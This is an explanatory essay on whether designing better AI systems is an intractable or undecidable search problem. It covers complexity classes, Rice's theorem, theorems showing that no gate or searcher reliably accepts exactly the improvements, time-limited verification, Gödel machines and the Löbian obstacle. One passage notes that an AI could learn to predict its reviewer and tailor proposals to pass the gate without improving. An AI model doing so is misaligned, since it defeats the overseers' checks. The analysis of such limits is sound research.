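# Whether designing better AI systems is itself an intractable search problem

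## AI design treated as a search problem

An AI system's design consists of the network it runs on, the numbers inside that network, the procedure that trained it and the software around it. AI developers search for designs that work better than the ones they have. A machine could take over that search, and the argument about how far it would get usually starts from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the passage and adds that many people have since questioned that conclusion.

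Some doubts about self-improving AI come from mathematics. On this view, better designs may well exist, but finding them takes more computation than anyone could ever have, so a machine that tried to improve itself would soon get stuck.

### Design spaces, scores and three tasks

A design space is the set of all designs that a search may choose from. If an engineer builds a network with 30 layers and has 10 options for each layer, the design space contains $10^{30}$ possible networks. To compare them, the engineer needs a numerical score for each design. The true score is what people care about, such as how useful the system will be across everything they ask of it, but nobody can measure it directly. Engineers instead measure a proxy score, such as the share of questions on a fixed test that the system answers correctly.

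Even the proxy takes time to compute, because an engineer usually has to train a network before testing it. If each network took only one second and a million computers worked in parallel, scoring all $10^{30}$ networks would still take about $3 \times 10^{16}$ years, more than two million times the age of the universe.

Few people need the best of the $10^{30}$, though, and the debate often runs together three tasks whose costs have little to do with each other:

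- **Finding the best design.** This means ruling out every rival. Even someone who already held the best network could not know it without an argument that covered all the others.
- **Finding an improvement**, that is, a change that gives a design with a higher true score than the current one. A 30-layer network has only 270 neighbours that differ from it in a single layer (nine alternatives in each of 30 places), and an engineer can score 270 networks. Perhaps none of them is better. The engineer can then sample more widely, at a cost that depends on how common better designs are. If one design in a thousand beats the current one, random picking takes a thousand tries on average, whether the space holds a million designs or $10^{30}$.
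- **Deciding whether a given change is an improvement.** Only the old design and the new one matter here, so the size of the space drops out. The difficulty is that engineers compare proxy scores, and the true scores may differ. A procedure that always finishes and accepts or rejects a proposed change is a gate.

The word "design" also covers four levels. The weights are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which training sets. The architecture is the network's layout, meaning which operations it uses and how they connect. The learning algorithm is the rule by which training changes the weights. The whole system includes everything else as well, such as the data, the surrounding code and the hardware. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Companies routinely train networks of that size, so a huge design space does not by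 itself make a search hopeless. A theorem about one level also does not automatically apply to another. Choosing weights could be hard in the worst case while better learning algorithms remained easy to find, or the other way round.

### Undecidable, P, NP and NP-hard

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly on every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in all cases. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when it runs on its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When D runs on its own text, whatever H predicts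 about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still settle the question for particular programs, and programmers routinely do.

No program can solve an undecidable problem, however long it runs. Most of the other results in this debate concern problems that a computer could solve eventually, where the difficulty is how long that takes. A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$. For an input of length 100, $n^2$ is ten thousand, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

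A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is trivial because it only means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

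NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Those that also belong to NP are called NP-complete. The friends problem, for groups of any size, is NP-complete. Two other examples are the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a tour through a set of cities can be shorter than a given length, and 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Programs can quickly translate each of these problems into the others, so either they all have fast methods or none does.

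NP-hardness describes the worst case, the hardest inputs of a given size, which may never occur in practice. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects examples of how far practice can differ from the worst case. People have found the exact shortest tour through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. One planning program solved a satellite-scheduling problem by turning it into a logical formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and the search took 14.5 seconds. A problem is intractable when it needs more computation than could ever be available once inputs reach a useful size, so a proof that some version of AI design is NP-hard is not enough to show that AI design is intractable.

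### Where P versus NP stands in December 2026

A critic who concludes from "NP-hard" that no fast method exists also assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP is now the biggest open problem in mathematics, since the Riemann hypothesis has been settled. He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime.

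A proof is difficult because it has to rule out every fast algorithm, including very odd ones. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow describes a mock method for the friends problem that computes a list of numbers from the table of friendships and reads the answer off the gap between two of them. The method does not work, but a proof must rule it out along with infinitely many others. One reader objected that the halting problem also involves infinitely many candidate programs, yet has a short proof. Another replied that the halting result is much easier to prove because it sets no time limit.

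AI systems settled several related questions in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, though Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brings P versus NP closer to being resolved. Later that month, OpenAI's model refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis states that every method for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. The model found a method that needs roughly $2^{n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input.

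Critics who based lower bounds on the exponential-time hypothesis have therefore lost their premise, although the bounds could still be true, as Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so it does not refute P ≠ NP, and the method gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the settings in OpenAI's paper, that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm changes nothing in practice.

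The November result points the other way. Models at Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), researchers had regarded it as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP itself remains unproved. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not transfer because computing by addition and multiplication alone could be much weaker than ordinary computing.

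It is unclear how much settling P versus NP would matter for AI design. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could still work fine on the problems people care about.

### The objection as premises

Stripped down, the mathematical objection to Good has two premises and a conclusion.

1. To improve itself, an AI must solve a design task: it must get from its present design to one with a higher true score.
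2. That task is intractable, or even undecidable.
3. So self-improvement stalls.

The conclusion follows only if both premises concern the same task. The first premise requires a better design, but many of the theorems that people cite for the second are about the best design, or about a method that succeeds on every possible input. Defenders of the objection have to close that gap, and they try to do so in different ways. Some argue that nobody can recognise a better design in general, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy does using Rice's theorem, a broad extension of the halting result. Others accept that a better design would be recognisable but deny that any search could find it, because the search is NP-hard or because good designs are too rare. Still others accept that a system might find a better design by chance but doubt that it could ever confirm the change was safe to adopt.

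A softer form of the argument needs no impossibility theorem. Yudkowsky, who argues in the same paper for fast self-improvement, calls the opposing case an "intelligence fizzle". In that case, most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy gains run out early, so work of amount $w$ produces an improvement of only about $\log(w)$. Reinvesting that gain hardly helps. With a million units of work, the first gain is about 14 units, and adding those 14 to the million raises the next gain by roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Ramez Naam similarly argues that the difficulty of designing a mind may grow with the square of its intelligence. Both arguments depend on an assumed curve, and the two sides disagree about its shape.

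*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs a broader argument about everything an AI might do, including designing AI. According to this argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, and agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. The best agent therefore handles only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gains only slightly more from them, and changes little in the long run. The essay disputes every step, and it answers the last by pointing out that small advantages compound. For example, a chess engine that would win about 94% of single games against the strongest human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

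### Chip layout and memory management

One early version of the objection, from an online forum, is about particular design tasks. Laying out a circuit board involves a variant of the travelling salesman problem. Managing memory involves graph colouring, which means assigning colours to points so that no two linked points match. The points can represent pieces of data and the colours storage slots, with links between pieces that a program needs at the same time. Both problems are NP-complete. To make its hardware faster and its software leaner, an AI would have to solve them repeatedly, on ever larger inputs. According to the argument, if P and NP differ "in a strong sense", each round of redesign would take far more computation than the last and returns would quickly diminish.

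The argument's proponent conceded that the theorems describe growth as inputs get ever larger, so the computation might be manageable at the sizes engineers care about. The proponent also conceded that the average case might be easy even if the worst case is not, and that the circuits people want to build might be regular enough for specialised methods to exploit. Others in the discussion replied that hardware and software had been improving quickly for decades despite these hard problems, and that a system could improve itself a great deal by solving easier ones.

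The most direct reply is that engineers settle for approximate solutions to these problems, and a board whose wiring is 1% longer than the optimum still works. For some problems, theory guarantees a decent approximation. Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a fast method from 1976 that always finds a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length, provided the direct route between two cities is never longer than a detour. Nobody improved that guarantee until 2020, and then only by one part in $10^{36}$. In practice, tours are much closer to the shortest length than the guarantee requires, as the 1.9-million-city example shows.

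Approximation also has limits, and one of OpenAI's October proofs strengthened them. It proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of a system of simple equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Podcast about the Topic* that, as a result, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation technique is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. This narrows the reply but doesn't defeat it, because these are again worst-case results and the circuits that engineers lay out may not be worst cases.

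Human engineers face the same limits. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would plausibly constrain brains as much as computers, and that machines could overtake people just by having better imperfect heuristics. That seems right for chip layout, partly because it is easy to measure which of two layouts has the shorter wire length. Comparing two AI programs is much less straightforward, and approximation does not answer the objection that no general method can tell which one is better.

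## Rice's theorem and recognising a better program

The halting problem concerns one question about programs, whether they ever stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that nearly every other question about what programs do is undecidable too. If "is this program more intelligent than the current one?" is such a question, no general method can answer it, and a machine searching for a better version of itself might not be able to tell when it had found one.

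### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no program can read the text of an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether that program has the property. A program's behaviour is which output it gives for each input, and on which inputs it never gives one. "Plays perfect chess" is a property of behaviour, because two programs that always choose the same moves either both have it or both lack it. Being shorter than 100 lines is not a property of behaviour, because two programs can behave identically and differ in length. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

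Chess gives a concrete proof. A perfect chess program exists in principle, because chess has finitely many positions and a program could work through all of them, though no real computer would ever finish. Call this program C, and suppose that somebody had a tester T that could tell, for any program, whether it plays perfect chess. Now take any program M and any input x, and write a new program Q that does two things when it receives a chess position:

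1. It runs M on x and ignores the output.
2. It runs C on the position and plays the move that C chooses.

If M stops on x, Q plays perfect chess after a delay. If M runs forever, Q never makes a move. T would determine which from the text of Q, without running Q, and its verdict would reveal whether M stops on x. T would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so T cannot exist.

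The same proof works for any other property that a program which never answers would lack. If such a program has the property, as with "never makes an illegal move", the proof uses the opposite property ("makes an illegal move at some point"), since a tester for a property is also a tester for its opposite.

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this construction to AI safety in a 2021 paper. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reproduces their idea as a two-line program that runs an arbitrary program and then does something unsafe. Anyone who could always tell whether such code was safe could solve the halting problem. According to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Alfonseca and colleagues also hold that people may not know when superintelligent machines have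 arrived, because deciding whether a machine is smarter than humans runs into the same limit.

### Yampolskiy and Wiedermann

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses Rice's theorem to argue against building a self-improving AI by Levin search. In this approach, the system considers all possible source code up to some length and selects a version that it can prove to be an improvement. It has to test the candidates, and Yampolskiy objects that no test can establish whether an arbitrary program is very intelligent.

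He presents this only as a limit on this kind of search, and he grants that programs people design for a specific goal avoid the problem. He raises other difficulties for those programs, such as how to compare one that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Even for Levin search the objection is not decisive, because a search that accepts only proven improvements doesn't have to classify every program and can skip those it fails to prove anything about.

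Yampolskiy also summarises a related argument by Wiedermann about the limits of machine intelligence. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks undecidable problems by the number of alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" needed to state them. The halting problem is at level $\Sigma_1$ because it is the question of whether *there is* a step at which a program stops. The next level, $\Sigma_2$, includes questions such as whether *there is* an input on which a program is still running after *every* number of steps. Wiedermann argues that human-level intelligence is no higher than $\Sigma_2$ and that an AI that reached human level would be unlikely to go further.

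His reason is that extra computing power hardly helps with such problems. The busy beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a simple machine with $k$ internal states can take before it stops. The answer is 47,176,870 for five states and more than $10^{2879}$ for six. As $k$ grows, the answer eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute, so even exponentially improving hardware could not keep up.

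This would not stop the machine that Good imagined. Wiedermann reserves the word "superintelligence" for the ability to solve problems that people could not solve even in principle, and he accepts that machines will solve the problems people can solve much faster and more reliably. Designing AI systems is one of the problems people can solve. It is also doubtful that people have any ability beyond that of ordinary computers. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues from physics that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any physical process. If so, it can simulate a brain.

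### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

A self-improving system has to compare programs, which is slightly different from testing a single program for intelligence. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study whether a gate, such as a set of tests or a second model acting as reviewer, can make that comparison reliably. In their model, an AI proposes a change to itself, such as a code patch or new weights.

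A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either is easy alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Theorem 1 rules out having both, even for a very simple true score that is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

To prove this, suppose that a gate V were both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that p scores 0. Now consider a program q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q itself, and then makes the verdict wrong:

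$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if V accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if V rejects } q \end{cases}$$

V always finishes, so q does too, and there are two cases.

- **V accepts q.** Then q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than p. V has accepted a change that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- **V rejects q.** Then q outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than p. V has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

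Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that q exists, even though its definition looks circular because q has to pass its own text to the gate. For every mechanical procedure f that turns one program text into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Here f turns any text e into the program "run V on p and e, then output 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects", and q is a program that behaves exactly as f(q) does.

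The proof uses a toy score, but the argument works for any true score that depends only on behaviour, provided some possible behaviour scores higher than another. If the true score were strength at chess, q would play like the old program when the gate accepts it and like a stronger program when the gate rejects it. Fox, who analyses the traits of machines in a separate mathematical framework, concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a trait such as intelligence is undecidable. That matters less for Theorem 1, because a score for how well a program answers questions or plays games does depend only on behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover changes that only make a program faster, because two programs that give the same answers can take very different amounts of time.

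Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, so Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also proves that improvement is undecidable in general. Moser and colleagues' proof has the advantage of constructing the program that defeats the gate. Real systems could defeat a gate in a similar way, because an AI that has learned to predict its reviewer can tailor its proposals to the reviewer instead of making them better.

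### Searching instead of judging

To improve, a system needs to find only one change that makes it better, not judge every possible change correctly. Rice's theorem does not cover the easier task of finding one such change, which is also closer to what the objection to Good requires.

Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, a program that always finishes. It receives the current program p and the source code of a generator, which produces an endless list of proposed replacements for p. The searcher must either return a proposal from the list or report that it found no improvement. It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement. They prove in Theorem 2 that no searcher is both sound and weakly complete for every generator.

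This time the program that defeats the searcher is on the generator's list. Let p score 0 as before. The generator proposes a program q first and then proposes p forever. When q runs, it runs the searcher on p and this generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher chooses q and 1 if it does not. (Kleene's theorem again allows the self-reference.) If the searcher chooses q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement on p. If the searcher does not choose q, then q scores 1, so the list contains an improvement and the searcher must return something. It can then return only p, which is not an improvement on itself.

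Theorem 2 narrows the gap between the undecidability results and actual self-improvement, but it depends heavily on the rule that the searcher must choose from the generator's list. Anyone free to write their own program could immediately beat p with one that outputs 1. The theorem shows that no searcher can succeed with every source of proposals, including one built to defeat it. Improvements could still be easy to find among the proposals made by engineers or by AI systems trying to help them.

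### Randomness, secrecy and human reviewers

Proposition 1 in Moser and colleagues' paper rules out one kind of gate that is usually but not always right, namely one that flips coins, always finishes, and gives the right verdict with a probability of at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. If such a gate existed, an ordinary program could run it on every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that it accepts, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which Theorem 1 shows is impossible. The program can try every sequence because a gate that always finishes has only finitely many. With at most 20 flips, for example, there are about a million.

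The proposition concerns a gate that is usually right on *every* pair, so there could still be a gate that is always right on most of the pairs it is given in practice and wrong on a few strange ones.

Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. Changing the gate over time doesn't help either, because Theorem 1 applies separately to every state the gate can be in.

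Moser and colleagues exempt a gate that consults a person because, they say, it is not a computable procedure. This exemption is questionable, because if Fox is right that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process, a human reviewer who always reaches a verdict is under the same limit as an automated one. In that case, no software engineer has ever been able to recognise every improvement without error. Yet engineers have been improving software for decades, so progress in software does not seem to have needed the error-free recognition that these theorems rule out.

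### What changes with a time limit

Theorem 3 restores the guarantees by setting three limits: $T$ steps for running a program, $B$ proposals to consider, and $T_E$ steps for generating each proposal. The bounded score of a program is 1 if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps on the input 0, and otherwise it is 0. Moser and colleagues' searcher then does the obvious thing:

1. It runs the current program for at most $T$ steps and records its bounded score.
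2. It generates the first $B$ proposals one at a time, skipping any that take more than $T_E$ steps to generate.
3. It runs each proposal for at most $T$ steps and returns the first whose bounded score is higher than the current program's.
4. If none is higher, it reports that it found no improvement.

This takes at most about $B(T_E + T) + T$ simulated steps. With 1,000 proposals and two time limits of a billion steps each, a computer simulating a billion steps per second would need about 33 minutes. Everything the searcher returns has a higher bounded score, and if all $B$ proposals are generated in time, the searcher never misses an improvement among them.

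The trap no longer works because q has to run the searcher inside itself to contradict it. The searcher may spend up to $T$ steps on each program it simulates, so running the whole search takes longer than $T$, and q cannot produce an output in time. Its bounded score is 0, so the searcher is right not to choose it. The limits can vary with the programs being compared, as long as the searcher can compute them before it starts.

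Engineers already work within limits like these, giving each test a maximum running time and trying a finite number of candidates. Moser and colleagues note that automated research systems do the same. A time limit removes the undecidability, but the bounded score is only a proxy for the true score. A program that gives the right answer just after the time limit counts as a failure, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of accepted changes in which the bounded score rises each time while the true score falls.

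### Choosing programs that are easy to assess

Most replies to arguments from Rice's theorem point out that it rules out a single procedure that works for arbitrary programs. A designer only has to assess the programs under consideration, and can favour ones that are easy to assess. CSER notes that the behaviour of a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable, and that researchers have also verified an operating system. In an online discussion titled *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, one commenter points to the programming languages Idris and Coq, in which every program that passes the language's built-in checks is certain to stop.

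*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from components that provably have a desired property, combined only through operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

Some improvements can come with a guarantee for the same reason. Suppose a program plans delivery routes, and an engineer has a new method but cannot predict how well it will work. The engineer can write a program that runs both methods, with a time limit on the new one, and returns the shorter valid route. This program needs more running time, but its routes are never longer than the old program's, and the engineer doesn't have to analyse the new method to know this. The approach works because two routes are easy to compare, which is not true of, say, two pieces of medical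 advice.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its own operation, so assessing the machine would mean assessing arbitrary programs. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't do this, and that an AI with problems to solve would mostly run programs that are likely to finish. The first point looks weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run code, but developers can put a time limit on whatever the agents run.

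Melo and colleagues describe how such limits work for language models. A model generates text piece by piece until it produces a marker that ends the text. It is not guaranteed to produce that marker, so developers cap the length. An agent that calls the model in a loop may also run forever, so it needs its own cap.

Even if a program is certain to stop, its other properties may be undecidable if it accepts inputs of any size. Consider a program that receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and runs some machine M for $a$ steps. If M has stopped by then, the program returns $a + b - 1$, and otherwise it returns $a + b$. This program always stops, but it adds correctly on every input only if M never stops. No general method can decide whether such programs add correctly. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed stopping also makes other properties decidable, but this is true only if input size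 is limited too. An ordinary neural network meets both conditions because it performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so a program could in principle check its behaviour on every possible input.

### Undecidable problems with solvable cases

An undecidable problem can have solvable cases that nobody designed to be solvable. For example, no program can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but as CSER notes, Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

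By late 2026, AI systems had proved two much harder results, VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture. The undecidability of mathematics did not prevent this, because the systems needed proofs of particular statements, not a method that would work for every statement. A self-improving AI similarly needs particular improvements.

A proof may be very hard to find, but once somebody has found it, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm it mechanically. A better program comes with no such certificate. A program could list every theorem of a formal system by generating all possible proofs one after another, but Moser and colleagues point out that no program can list every true improvement. Showing that program q beats program p may require showing that p never stops, which running p cannot do. A system that accepts only proven improvements, as in Schmidhuber's design for a self-rewriting program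 called the Gödel machine, therefore misses infinitely many improvements.

A time limit mostly removes the difference between confirming an improvement and checking a proof. A gate can run both programs until the limit and compare their bounded scores, which is as mechanical as checking a proof.

### Finite does not mean cheap

One can accept all this and still argue that assessing a new network is decidable but intractable. Checking every input is infeasible. Melo and colleagues note that a network whose input has $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible inputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, that is $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$.

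More ingenious methods run into a worst-case barrier too. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. One can see why it is NP-hard by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause such as "x or y or not z", it has a unit that computes

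$$\max(0,\; z - x - y).$$

This is 1 if all three parts of the clause are false (x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1), and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum of these units, so it counts the clauses that the input fails to satisfy. The output can be 0 only if some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. A fast method that always tells whether a ReLU network ever outputs 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

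Verification can be harder still for programs that run in loops and store information. A computer with $M$ bits of memory has $2^M$ possible states. If it runs for more than $2^M$ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same steps forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for any real computer, but deciding it this way could take about $10^{2466}$ steps with just one kilobyte of memory.

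Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues against the proposal to make AI verifiable by keeping it finite, on the grounds that verifying a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

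Gumbau Mezquita adds that a guarantee for a self-modifying AI would have to cover every finite system the AI might become. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide which logical statements hold in all finite structures. This would rule out certifying all future versions of an AI in advance. But a gate only has to judge one proposed version at a time, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that verifying one fixed system at one moment is possible in principle.

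The hardness results are a serious obstacle to a gate that requires certainty about every input, such as one that accepts a change only if the new network never does worse than the old one. They matter less for a gate that compares average performance. Moser and colleagues show that a program can compute an agent's exact average reward in a simulated environment if everything about the simulation is suitably finite, but their method goes through every possible course of events. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be $10^{20}$ courses of events. An engineer who needs only an estimate can run the agent 10,000 times and count the successes. The measured success rate will be within one percentage point of the true rate at least 95% of the time, no matter how many courses of events are possible.

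The estimate is useful only if the simulated runs resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. Sampling also tends to miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in a million runs has about a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 simulated runs.

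## Self-improvement that waits for a proof

Testing a new program on a sample of cases can miss a rare fault. A self-improving system could avoid that risk by adopting only changes it has proved to be improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the standard design of this kind, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites.

### How a Gödel machine works

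A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning program, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the computer's memory;
- the machine's own starting code;
- the environment, including how it may respond to the machine's actions;
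- the utility, which is the quantity to maximise, usually the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's lifetime;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.

Like the self-referring programs in the undecidability proofs, the machine can contain a full description of its own code. It then goes through these steps:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something observed in the computer's memory, so no invalid step can get in.
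2. Each small program can also write a candidate rewrite, which is code that would change the machine.
3. The searcher checks whether a proof ends in the "target theorem". This theorem states that running the candidate at a given time yields higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
4. If it does, and that time has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

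The proof can compare the two utilities without calculating either. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for years, the proof may only need to show that the time saved exceeds the time spent on the change.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that the target theorem compares it with continuing to search, which includes the option of adopting any better rewrite found later. Suppose one rewrite is ready and would add 10 units of utility, while further search would find another that adds 12. If the extra search reduces utility by 3 units, waiting yields a net gain of only 9, and the machine should switch now. If it reduces utility by 1 unit, waiting yields 11, so the target theorem is false and a machine with true axioms will not prove it.

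This optimality is relative to the axioms and the original searcher. The comparison excludes any rewrite the searcher would never find, even a far better one. If the axioms about the environment are false, a proof could justify a harmful change.

### Why a proof gate misses improvements

A gate that accepts only proven improvements is sound if its proof system proves only true statements. Moser and colleagues show that the gate still misses infinitely many improvements, because a program can list all the provable ones but no program can list all the true ones.

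To see why no program can list the true ones, take the toy score again, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let q be a program that outputs 1 immediately. For any program M, let p be a program that runs M and then outputs 1. If M stops, p scores 1 and q is no better. If M runs forever, p scores 0 and q is an improvement. A complete list of improvements would therefore contain "replace p with q" exactly when M runs forever. We could then find out whether M stops by running M and watching the list until either M stopped or the replacement appeared. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no program can produce such a list.

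Some true improvements must therefore lack proofs. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand to the program that lists the provable ones, and the list would be complete after all. So there are infinitely many. Stronger axioms would prove some of them, but the same argument applies to the stronger system.

Schmidhuber accepts that such limits exist, but argues that a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events, so theorems about infinitely many cases hardly matter to it. That seems right, for the same reason that comparing programs becomes decidable when they have a time limit. He also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This is less convincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes based on tests. In practice, most of the improvements missed by requiring a proof would be ones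 whose proofs are too long to find, or whose value depends on facts that nobody has written down as axioms.

### The Löbian obstacle

If a rewrite keeps a proof searcher, the new version will approve rewrites of its own. To prove that the first rewrite is safe, the machine must show that these later decisions will be good without knowing what they are. The natural argument is that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that the second step is a problem when the successor uses the same proof system. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

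Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through a simple model. An agent has a default action. Another component may suggest a different action, along with a proof in some theory $T$ that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof fails. Now suppose that the suggestion is to become a successor built in the same way, with the same theory. The natural argument then requires $T$ to prove, for every statement $\varphi$, that

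$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true.}$$

Let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, the formula then says that $T$ does not prove 0 = 1, which means that $T$ is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows more generally that $T$ can prove the formula for a given $\varphi$ only if it already proves $\varphi$. In this model, the agent could show that its successor's proofs are reliable only if it had already proved that no possible action is worse than the successor's default.

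Simply adding the formula to $T$ as an axiom makes $T$ inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the "procrastination paradox". An agent's goal is for someone or something to press a button, at any time. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again. If it may assume that whatever its successor proves is true, it can argue that the successor will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later, so waiting looks safe. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

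One way around the obstacle is to use a series of theories. The first, $T_0$, is standard set theory, and each $T_{n+1}$ adds the assumption that $T_n$ proves only truths. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, but after seven rewrites it reaches $T_0$ and has to stop. Fallenstein also found an infinite series in which the rewrites never run out, because each theory can prove that the *next* one is reliable for certain statements. These are statements such as "the system never causes a disaster", which a program can check up to any given time.

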